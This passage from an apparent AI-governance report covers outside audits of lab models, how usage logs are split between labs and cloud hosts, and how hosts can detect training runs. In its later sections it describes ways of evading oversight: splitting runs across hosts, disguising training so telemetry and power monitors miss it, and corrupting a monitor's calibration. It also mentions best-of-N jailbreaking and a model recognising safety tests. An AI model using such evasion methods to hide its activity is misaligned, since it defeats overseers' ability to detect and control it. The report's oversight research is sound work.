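| The host has a licensed copy for its own products | Probably some of the host's engineers | The host, and probably the lab | For OpenAI's models on Azure: Microsoft hosts them without any link to OpenAI's services |

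### Could Microsoft show its copy to an outsider?

Microsoft is probably technically able to give an auditor white-box access to an OpenAI model without OpenAI's help. Whether it may legally do so depends on unpublished contract terms, so the best available guide is what technology licences usually contain.

A licence normally limits what the holder may do with the technology and forbids the holder to disclose secrets. It often makes an exception for contractors who help with permitted work and agree to the same secrecy. Under such terms, Microsoft could hire a security firm to examine a model before adding it to Copilot, but it probably could not invite an independent auditor to study the weights and publish the findings without OpenAI's consent. If it did, OpenAI could sue for breach of contract and perhaps for misuse of trade secrets.

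A government's access depends on whether it can compel disclosure. Confidentiality clauses usually let a company disclose what the law requires, often after notifying the other party. So a valid order would probably override Microsoft's promise to OpenAI, but a voluntary request from a government evaluator would not. The FTC's compulsory orders covered only documents and written answers, and a demand for working access to a model could raise legal questions that those orders did not raise.

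Microsoft's copy would also be a poor substitute for OpenAI's cooperation in some audits. Microsoft may not have the models that OpenAI uses only internally. Azure applies its own content filters to prompts and replies, so a dangerous request that fails there might still work in ChatGPT. For an audit of the weights themselves, such as a search for a hidden backdoor, Microsoft's copy would be as good as OpenAI's if it was the same version.

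### The security case against outside access

Labs refuse access mainly because they cannot recall stolen weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief could run the model without the lab's safeguards and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. Labs also worry that access could reveal methods they spent years developing, and that an intruder could use an evaluator's account to tamper with the model.

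In 2023, Meta distributed LLaMA, a model then under development, to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite the leak as an example of accidental exposure. It is a strong argument against sending evaluators a copy of the weights, but it doesn't show much about the risk of letting them work on machines that the lab controls.

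Hurel and colleagues ran their study through a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the think tank that published it. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 on how to define the risks of outside evaluation, how those risks vary with the type of access, and how to reduce them. Across the workshops and separate consultations, they drew on 39 experts, including AI engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from frontier labs and governments. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

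Google funded the work. It also develops AI models, hosts them and invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in how dangerous outside access appears. But the paper argues for wider access under better controls, so it is hard to dismiss as a defence of secrecy.

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories:

- Model theft means obtaining a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, in which someone trains another model on a huge number of the original's answers.
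- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation means changing the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave.
- A jailbreak or safety bypass gets around the safeguards and leaves the model unchanged.
- Accidental exposure needs no attacker, only a mistake such as a badly configured storage folder.
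- Credential compromise is the theft of an evaluator's login.
- Access persistence means that an account still works after the evaluation has ended, and somebody exploits it.

They add weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome. They then use a matrix to rate how much each type of access contributes to each danger, with a dash for combinations they consider not applicable.

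| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
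| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections around the model | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

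A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without this type of access, not that an attack is likely. The ratings draw on expert judgement, published research and known incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples did not involve evaluations. These include OpenAI's complaint that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models, and the American prosecution of a former Google employee over stolen trade secrets.

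The matrix is most useful for separating requests that people tend to group together as "white-box". Changing a model's internals gets four high ratings, more than any other type of access, while reading them gets two, for theft and accidental exposure. A lab can reduce both risks by keeping the weights on its own system. A lab that refuses to let an auditor alter its production model may still have little reason to stop the auditor from measuring some activations.

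Hurel and colleagues consider access to computing infrastructure the hardest kind to detect and revoke, and a cloud host has it every day. Yet they make either the lab alone or the lab and the evaluator jointly responsible for controls. They give the host no duties, even though some of the controls they recommend, such as protected areas inside a chip, would need the host's help on rented machines.

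The study covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators or law enforcement. Its ratings therefore don't estimate the risk from a regulator's own inspectors, who may work under different laws and security rules.

### The evaluators' reply

Evaluators answer that refusing access also has dangers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope and say it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. This undersells black-box tests, which can measure what a model does under pressure. But they are weak at finding a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers. An evaluator with access to gradients, which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would affect the output, can search for such phrases more efficiently than by guessing.

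Tlaie and Farrell also point to industries that already give inspectors access to confidential material. Auditors of very large online platforms in the European Union can get access to source code, and assessors of high-risk medical devices often review algorithms and training data. Labs could object that a frontier model is more dangerous in the wrong hands than a social network's source code. That is a fair objection to copying the weights, but a weaker one if the weights stay where they are.

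Tlaie and Farrell accept that foreign governments and other capable attackers threaten remote evaluations, and they propose combining secure technology, physical safeguards and legal agreements. They disagree with cautious labs mainly about timing. A lab can say that it will allow inspection once good methods exist, but Tlaie and Farrell fear that delay will let weak practices become standard. They suggest starting with frontier models and high-stakes uses, which seems reasonable because a lab can test an inspection method on an older model before using it on its newest one.

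Several inspection methods are meant to give an auditor what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access, which is the ability to run any analysis on a model without copying its weights.

### A restricted research interface

The lab first loads the model onto machines that serve no customers. The auditor then sends a gateway requests such as "run these 500 prompts and measure the activations at layer 40" or "fine-tune a temporary copy on these examples". The gateway checks each request against a list of permitted operations, logs it and returns the results. When the audit ends, the lab deletes the temporary copies and closes the auditor's account.

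Auditors could use an interface like this to train sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into features that people can often recognise. Tlaie and Farrell note that researchers have already done this for a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Auditors could also add a chosen pattern to the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. For example, if a feature became active when the model seemed to recognise a safety test, auditors could suppress it and check whether the model still behaved well.

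The lab has to limit the results, because activations can reveal weights. Suppose one step in the model multiplies a list of *d* numbers, *x*, by a grid of weights, *W*, to produce *y* = *Wx*. An auditor who sees *d* independent inputs and their outputs can arrange them as the columns of two grids, *X* and *Y*, and calculate *W* = *YX*⁻¹. Each word or word fragment the model processes supplies one input. If *d* is 10,000, roughly 7,500 words of ordinary text could be enough to recover the weights in that grid, apart from rounding errors. The gateway can prevent this by returning a summary instead of the raw activations, such as how accurately a classifier predicts deception from them.

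The lab has most of the duties in this arrangement. The host supplies isolated machines and keeps its own staff away from them, and the chip maker has no special duty. The auditor sees only what comes out of the gateway, so a dishonest lab, or a host that ran the interface, could substitute a better-behaved model.

### A supervised secure room

Lawyers in software disputes often inspect source code in a locked room, on a computer without an internet connection. A lab could let auditors inspect a model in a similar way. It would check their identities, take their phones and storage devices, and seat them at terminals with full access to the weights and activations. A supervisor would watch them work. Before the auditors left, somebody would check their notes and results for secrets, and the lab would wipe the machines afterward.

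A frontier model is too large to run on a desktop computer, so the terminals would have to connect to a data centre over a private link, or the auditors would have to go there. If the data centre belongs to a host, the host has to admit the auditors, isolate the machines and keep other customers' equipment out of reach. The lab provides the model, the tools and staff who can answer questions, and the chip maker again has no special role.

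A well-run inspection room protects the weights because auditors cannot memorise a trillion numbers. But they can remember an unusual design or training method, a danger Hurel and colleagues call capability reconstruction. In response, the lab can require auditors to sign a confidentiality agreement and ban them from working for competitors. The auditors need protection too, because a lab that checks their notes could remove embarrassing findings by calling them secrets. An agreement could limit removals to a fixed list of technical details and let a neutral person settle disputes.

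Tlaie and Farrell call on-site evaluation the preferred format but say it is not yet feasible. A company that already runs secure offices could probably set up a first version for one model and a few auditors. It would be much harder to offer rooms to many evaluators in several countries before every release.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses a protected area inside a chip, called a trusted execution environment, to hide data from the owner of the machine. The chip encrypts the memory that the protected program uses, so the host's operating system and hypervisor see only scrambled data. Nvidia sells AI chips with this feature. An inspection could work as follows:

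1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check its signatures.
2. The lab and the auditor agree on an inspection program and on what it may output. Each calculates the program's hash.
3. The host starts the program inside the protected area. The chip calculates the hash of the software it has loaded and signs it. This signed statement is the attestation.
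4. The lab checks the signature and the hash. If both are right, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only the protected program can read. The auditor sends its test questions in the same way.
5. The program runs the tests, releases the agreed results with a signature and erases the rest.

The auditor tests the model without receiving its weights. The lab does not see the test questions, so it cannot train its next model to pass that test. Because the results are signed, a regulator can later check which program produced them.

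The attestation alone does not prove that the lab supplied the right model. The program has to calculate a hash of the decrypted weights and include it in the results, and somebody has to compare that hash with the hash of the model that customers use. A host could help by publishing attested hashes of the models in its managed service. If the host has converted the weights, the auditor also needs the record of that conversion.

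Bedrock is a large working example of part of this method. AWS says that a security module called NitroTPM signs measurements of the services that handle weights and customers' prompts. Bedrock shows that a host can run commercial models on attested software. However, Amazon built this system to protect customers, and its account includes no model sizes, costs or test results, so it does not show how long a deep inspection would take or how much it would cost. Inspection software is likely to need more computing resources, because it has to save and analyse activations that an ordinary service discards.

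Each company has continuing duties. The lab must protect its decryption key and release it only to the agreed program. The host must provide suitable chips, install security updates and keep intruders away from the hardware. The chip maker must guard its signing keys, fix flaws and withdraw the certificates of chips that are no longer safe. If a model is spread over many chips, the lab and the host must also encrypt the connections between those chips.

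Even then, the auditor has to trust the host for some things. The host can switch off the machines or refuse to run the program. It also physically holds the chips, which gives it the best chance of a side-channel attack, one that infers secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through infrastructure as medium and name side-channel attacks as a cause.

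The protection is also weaker when the host makes its own security hardware. Microsoft could not forge Nvidia's signature on Nvidia chips in a Microsoft data centre unless Nvidia helped or somebody broke the chip's security. But Amazon owns Bedrock's data centres and also designed NitroTPM. An auditor who uses that module to confirm what Amazon is running is relying on Amazon's own signature, and would need an independent review of the module before treating it as outside evidence.

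## Who records and keeps the logs of model use

An investigator needs logs to find out what people asked a model to do last month, because even an exact copy of the model's weights doesn't contain that information. The company that runs the service usually has the logs.

Suppose a clerk at the insurance company in the earlier example asks the model to summarise a claim. The service checks the account and records the time, the model and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Automated classifiers scan the prompt, and later the reply, for signs of misuse. The service may save the prompt and reply to check for misuse later. If the clerk uses a feature that remembers earlier conversations, the service saves the text again under a different deletion rule. The insurer's own software may also keep a copy.

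Many providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), under which they discard prompts and replies after answering. Some records remain even then. Google, for example, records token counts and response times for billing and operations.

### The lab's own service

When a customer sends a request directly to OpenAI's API, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can include prompts, replies and classifier results. Conversations that a customer stores through the API remain until the customer deletes them, so an investigator may still find an old exchange after OpenAI has deleted the monitoring logs.

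Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention (ZDR), which has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can check them. OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and let staff read that content.

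Anthropic calls its most capable models, including Claude Fable, covered models and has a special rule for retaining their data. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it deletes their prompts and outputs after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires otherwise. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* gives a limit of two years for flagged material. Under Anthropic's policy, a small group of approved reviewers can read flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records every time they do. An auditor could use that log to check whether anyone at Anthropic looked at a suspicious conversation at the time.

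### The same request through a host

On Amazon Bedrock, what Amazon keeps depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps every prompt and reply for the Fable models for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. It stores no text from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only traffic that a classifier flags, also for up to 30 days. Amazon says it gives none of this text to Anthropic or OpenAI.

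Bedrock customers choose a retention setting, and Bedrock blocks requests to any model that needs more retention than the setting allows. But a setting that allows retention does not prove that logs exist. If an insurer permits Amazon's review in order to use Fable, its requests to Opus 4.8 still leave no stored text. An investigator therefore has to find out both how the customer configured the account and which model answered.

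On Claude Platform on AWS, by contrast, Anthropic handles the retained data as it does for its own API, so two insurers that both buy Claude from Amazon could have their logs held by different companies.

Google's rules also vary by model. For most of its own models, Google may log prompts when a classifier finds something suspicious and keep them for up to 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. For other companies' most capable models, including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Google logs all prompts and replies for up to 30 days. The contract for these models, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, lets Google store the text outside the customer's account and have authorised staff read it when necessary.

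Google and Anthropic contradict each other about whether Anthropic receives this text. Google tells customers that they must share their data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google doesn't mention any later Fable model in this instruction, so it may be left over from an earlier arrangement. Google also says that model providers use automated tools to analyse the logs, which they could perhaps do without taking a copy. An auditor would need both companies to confirm in writing whether Anthropic receives the text.

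Microsoft checks the use of OpenAI's models on Azure for patterns of abuse and may select a sample of a suspicious customer's prompts and replies for review. AI models do most of the reviewing, and Microsoft says it does not store text for this automated review. It stores text for human review, and authorised Microsoft employees can retrieve that text by request number after a manager approves, but OpenAI has no access to it.

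Microsoft does not state in its current terms how long it keeps this store. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a post on Microsoft's question forum, a customer (Simon, 2025) pointed out that the terms no longer included a promise to store all prompts for up to 30 days. Someone replied that the limit still applied, but a forum reply is weak evidence for an investigator to plan a timetable around.

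By contrast, Anthropic operates Claude on Azure. In its launch announcement, Microsoft named Anthropic as the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic is therefore responsible for any retained prompts, even though the model runs on Azure.

| Channel | Text kept by default | Who may review it | Zero retention | What the lab receives | Terms and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
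| OpenAI's API | Logs of all use, up to 30 days | OpenAI | With OpenAI's approval | Its own logs | OpenAI, undated, late 2026 |
| Anthropic's API, Fable models | All, 30 days; longer if flagged | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Eligible customers, for now | Its own logs | Anthropic, in force 9 June 2026, later revised |
| Bedrock, Fable models | All, up to 30 days | Amazon | Eligible customers, for now | No text | AWS, undated, late 2026 |
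| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Amazon's automated systems | Eligible customers on request | No text | AWS, undated, autumn 2026 |
| Google Cloud, Fable and the main GPT models | All, up to 30 days | Google; labs' automated tools | With the lab's approval | Unclear for Anthropic | Google Cloud, 30 July 2026 |
| Google Cloud, most of Google's own models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google | Master Agreement customers exempt from this logging | Google is the lab | Google Cloud, undated |
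| Azure, OpenAI's models | A sample of suspicious traffic; no stated limit | Microsoft | Approved customers can turn storage off | No text | Microsoft, 3 October 2025 |
| Azure, Claude | Fable models, 30 days | Anthropic | Available; restricted for Fable | Its own logs | Microsoft, mid-2026; for Fable, Anthropic, in force 9 June 2026 |

### Misuse that a lab cannot see

OpenAI cannot read the text of a suspicious conversation with its models on Bedrock or Azure unless the customer passes it on. The same is true for Anthropic on Bedrock. A host could still tell a lab that a customer was abusing the lab's model without sharing any prompts, but Amazon and Microsoft do not say in these terms whether they do.

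Splitting logs between companies matters most for attacks that look harmless one request at a time. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave a subtler example in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in another conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation resembles ordinary research, but together they suggest an attack. If the first conversation took place on OpenAI's API and the second on Azure, each company would have a record of only one.

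A lab's published figures can have the same gap. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic lists 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material found by matching uploads against known files. It says this detection runs on its "first-party services", so the figure probably leaves out anything Amazon or Google found among their own Claude customers.

Keeping only flagged traffic also makes it hard to audit the classifiers. To measure how often a classifier misses misuse, an auditor has to examine the traffic it let through. Amazon keeps no such traffic for OpenAI's models on Bedrock, and keeps it for only 30 days for the Fable models.

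### Why customers want the separation

Many businesses choose a host's service because the lab does not get their data. They already have contracts and security reviews with Amazon or Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that trusts one more company with its data has to notify all its customers and update contracts. Some businesses also have rules about who may read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, which their own staff are already cleared to read. InfoQ quotes an engineer who expected Anthropic's role as operator on Azure to "ruffle some feathers" among German companies, because they can approve OpenAI's models on Azure much more easily.

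The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits these logs. Companies may not keep personal data longer than they need it, and a data processor may generally act only on the customer's instructions. The second rule probably explains why Google's addendum describes the customer as instructing Google to store the text. GDPR does not ban safety logs, but a hospital that lets an AI lab keep patients' details for 30 days has to justify the purpose, the period and the extra recipient.

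These are good reasons to keep a lab's staff from browsing customers' prompts, but weaker reasons to keep no record at all, because customers can store the text themselves or encrypt it with their own keys.

### The new rules for the most capable models

Until mid-2026, Bedrock gave labs no access to customers' text. Anthropic then decided its newest models were too dangerous to run without a record, and from 9 June it required 30 days of retention for covered models on every platform.

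At first, the requirement also gave Anthropic the text. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers had to accept a setting called `provider_data_share`, which sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for storage and human review. Customers objected, and by 10 June Microsoft was limiting its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the policy. In an August risk report quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic said the policy "will be unpopular" with customers used to zero retention. It expected to lose business as a result, especially if competitors did not do the same.

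Amazon has since replaced the setting with one under which it does the review itself. It says it does not share customers' content with labs "today", which leaves open whether Anthropic received any while the June terms applied. Google also shortened the period allowed in Google Cloud's version of the addendum, from 60 days in the 27 May version to 30 days in the 30 July version.

OpenAI went further towards the customers' position with Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026). Customers keep the text on their own infrastructure, and automated systems search it for patterns across conversations. If the systems find one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the problem but cannot read the conversation. The customer can choose to share the text, for example to appeal against a suspension. OpenAI has since added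 the system to its list of data controls.

Anthropic announced a similar scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and they receive and investigate the warnings. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR, an option that lasts until 31 December on Bedrock. For now, some large banks and other regulated businesses may therefore leave no record of their prompts with Anthropic or the host.

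Both schemes should catch more misuse than scanning each request separately, but they make outside investigators depend on the customer. That works well if someone has stolen the customer's login, because the customer wants to know what happened, but badly if the customer's own managers are responsible for the misuse, since they control the storage and the keys.

Labs still have considerable power over whether logs are kept, even when they cannot read them. OpenAI has to approve zero data retention (ZDR) for its main models on Google Cloud, and Amazon consults the lab before granting it on Bedrock. An auditor could therefore ask a lab which customers it has exempted, and why, without seeing any prompts.

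### A hypothetical case: harm discovered after 45 days

Imagine that on 1 March an attacker prepares to break into a hospital's network. The attacker asks about a weakness in the hospital's software through the lab's own service, which keeps all text for 30 days, and about remote access through Host A, which keeps flagged prompts for 90 days. The attacker then uses a stolen login for the insurer's account at Host B to ask how to avoid security software. Host B leaves storage to the customer. The hospital discovers the break-in on 15 April, 45 days later.

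| Service | Text available on 15 April | Other records that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own service, 30 days | None, unless the lab flagged it, the law required it or the user saved the conversation; routine deletion was on 31 March | Account details, times and token counts |
| Host A, 90 days if flagged | The prompt, if a classifier flagged it; deletion is due on 30 May | Account details, times, token counts and perhaps the classifier's result |
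| Host B, customer storage | The full exchange if the insurer turned on logging and kept the results; otherwise none | Host B's account and billing records; the insurer's login records |

In the best case, investigators recover the question about remote access and the whole exchange about security software. They know that the attacker used the lab's service for a few minutes on 1 March, but not what the first question was. They also don't have the reply from Host A, which kept only prompts. If the lab still has the same version of the model, they can send the prompt again. But a model's output is usually partly random, so the new reply is only an example of what the attacker might have received.

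In the worst case, no classifier flagged anything and the insurer saved nothing. The investigators then have only three accounts, some timestamps and some token counts. They may not realise that one person used all three accounts unless the companies compare payment details or network addresses.

The insurer could easily be in that position. On Google Cloud, for instance, the feature that copies requests and replies to a customer's own database is off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Anthropic recommends in *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* that customers keep at least the last 30 days of logs. An insurer that followed this advice and kept exactly 30 days would also have deleted the exchange by 15 April.

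A 60-day limit at the lab, like the one in Google's May addendum, would have saved the first conversation with 15 days to spare. If the attacker had kept using the lab's service until 20 March, the lab would still have the last five days of conversations on 15 April, but would lose another day's worth every day after that. Investigators should therefore ask all three companies to stop deleting records before trying to work out which one has the text they need.

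## What a host can and cannot see of a training run

A training run has no outside users who would have logs of it. An inspector who doubts the lab's account has to find out how much of it they can confirm from the host's records.

Suppose the imaginary lab rents 50,000 chips from Host A for 90 days. Host A knows who signed the contract, which machines it assigned, for how long and at what price. It can use its meters to measure how much power the machines draw and its switches to count the data that passes between them. It may also notice a job writing very large files to storage every few hours, which are probably checkpoints. It normally can't see the code, the training data or the results of the lab's own tests.

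*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) surveys what hosts collect, based on privacy policies, other public information and interviews with six commercial providers. The first five rows below follow its findings, which describe practice in early 2024.

| Record | Does the host have it? | Could the lab distort it? | What it tells an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, network addresses | Yes | Much of it can be faked | Who is behind the run |
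| Chips assigned and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all | The most computation the lab could have done |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably at some cost in speed | Whether the chips are working on one job |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | At some hosts | Yes, probably at some cost in speed | How much computation the chips did, and what kind |
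| Code, training data and settings | No | – | What the lab trained the model on, and how |
| Checkpoints and internal test results | At most as files it may be unable to read | – | When an ability appeared and what the lab knew about it |

A host could help an inspector check how large a training run was and when it happened, but could tell them almost nothing about whether the resulting model was dangerous.

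### Estimating the size of a run

The host can estimate the computation from four numbers:

computation = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. If each of the 50,000 chips can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and utilisation is 40%, then over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total is:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

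Host A knows the number of chips and the time from its bills, and the chip maker publishes the peak speed. Utilisation is the least certain number. Without measuring it, Host A could say only that the lab did at most 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, the total at 100% utilisation. The run passes 10²⁶ operations, a threshold in California's AI law, if utilisation exceeds about 26%. A lab could deny passing the threshold by claiming that its chips were often idle, and Host A would need readings from the machines to check that claim.

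The peak speed also depends on the format in which the chip stores numbers. Nvidia's A100 chip can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers as on 16-bit numbers. A host that assumes the wrong format can therefore misjudge the peak speed by a factor of two.

In a similar example from Heim and colleagues, about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips take 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at 34% utilisation. That chip count looks too high. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, roughly the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, about 38,000 chips would be enough.

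The estimate also covers everything the lab did with the chips. The lab might have used them for one large training run, for several small ones, or to serve a finished model to users, so the total is an upper limit on any single run at that host.

### Splitting a run between two hosts

If the lab splits the same run evenly between Host A and Host B, each host sees about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither can see that the whole run exceeded 10²⁶. The lab's legal duties would not change, but if it failed to report the run, no one could tell from either host's records alone.

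The simplest way to split a run is by time: the lab trains on Host A for 45 days, then copies the latest checkpoint to Host B and continues there. It could also train a copy of the model at each host and regularly combine what the copies have learned. Ordinary training combines the results after every step, which requires very fast connections, but newer methods need as little as one five-hundredth of the communication. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) cite INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet whose copies synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

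INTELLECT-1 was far smaller than a frontier model. Kryś and colleagues also report that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were each trained across several data centres, but each model's sites may have belonged to a single company. There seems to be no public example of a frontier lab splitting one run between competing hosts.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that hosts check a job's speed as well as its total operations. They would set the speed limit so low that training a frontier model under it would take at least three or four years. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years takes about 10¹⁸ operations per second. In the example, each host sees about ten times that rate, so either could flag its half of the run without knowing about the other half.

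However, about 2,600 chips at 40% utilisation would reach the same limit, and a company could easily use that many to serve a finished model. Hosts would have to investigate many innocent customers or find a way to tell training from other work.

If a lab splits a training run between two hosts, the hosts would have to compare records or send them to a central body to connect the halves. Seferis and Fist's method adds up the computation in a customer's successive jobs, along with any simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. They suggest including jobs as small as 10²⁴ operations, so that a lab can't avoid detection by cutting a run into a few dozen pieces. The method fails if the parts exchange almost no data, as they might if a lab trained separate sections of a model independently and joined them at the end. Seferis and Fist also treat outside traffic during training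 as suspicious, which is hard to justify now that labs train across several sites for ordinary reasons.

A developer could instead avoid large hosts. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training on many small clusters, each with the computing power of 16 H100s, over ordinary internet connections. The hardware for a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $31 million. A run of 10²⁶ would need 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion, and the model would be only as good as one trained efficiently in a single data centre with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller experiments, but they suggest that splitting a run between two big hosts would be far easier for a frontier lab.

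### Proposals for hosts to verify and report training

Heim and colleagues want hosts to monitor AI customers much as banks monitor theirs to prevent money laundering. Banks check who their customers are, keep records, look for suspicious transactions and report them. A host would identify any customer renting enough chips to train a frontier model and ask what the chips were for. It would compare the answer with its own measurements and investigate if the two did not match. It could also cut off a customer that broke the rules.

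The proposal's main attraction is that it mostly uses data hosts already collect. A 2023 US executive order took a step towards it by calling for hosts to report foreign customers' largest runs, but the order was revoked in January 2025.

A host could not use these records to check which data a lab trained on or whether it ran a promised safety test. Heim and colleagues suggest that labs might eventually prove such facts through confidential computing, without showing the host their code or data.

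In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a more demanding system. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The lab would keep a detailed record of each training run, and an inspector who retrieved a snapshot could ask the lab to prove which run had produced it. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly assemble a large number of unmonitored chips.

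Shavit's system could reveal much more about a training run than a host's bills can. But chip makers would have to cooperate, and labs would have to show inspectors records that they now keep secret. Heim and colleagues' version is easier to start with because a host can count chips and hours without new hardware.

### Telling training from other work

To answer a user, a model only has to turn an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimiser update, which makes the changes. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation for the same amount of text. The extra stages affect power, memory use and network traffic in ways that a lab can't easily hide without slowing its training.

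Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the built-in readings from Nvidia chips are enough to detect training (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). They recorded nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

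Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool the classifier. It judged the readings in five-second windows, so one trick was to place four seconds of training across the boundary between two windows, so that training filled less than half of each. Disguises designed with full knowledge of the classifier escaped it up to 94% of the time. After they retrained it on other disguises of this kind, it caught 43% to 87% of those it had not seen.

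Training spread over several chips was harder to hide because communication between the chips revealed it. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of these disguised runs on machines with up to eight chips. This is encouraging for detecting frontier training, which needs far more communication, but the classifier may not be as accurate on 50,000 chips.

A host is well placed to use this method because a customer normally can't alter the host's own readings. But the host and a regulator may disagree about how sensitive the classifier should be. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false alarms to miss fewer training runs, while a host would want to avoid accusing paying customers. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads to a report to the government.

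An inspector who doesn't trust the host's readings can measure the electricity directly. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Five-second recordings let them distinguish training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models their classifier had not been trained on.

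Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The most successful was to train only a small add-on to the model, in short bursts between long stretches of serving. The classifier caught this 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time when they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during the optimiser update.

A monitor can also learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a small model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained training, including disguised training, although it had been given no examples of training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

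The operator can ruin the monitor by training secretly while the inspector records the permitted work used to set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 18 short recordings of training to the 340 used for this, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely. It still raised no alarms on permitted work, so the inspector would have had no obvious sign of the problem.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines a method for detecting training runs with a single power meter for a whole facility, since anyone is unlikely to attach probes to 50,000 individual chips. In a large training run, the chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so their combined power use rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

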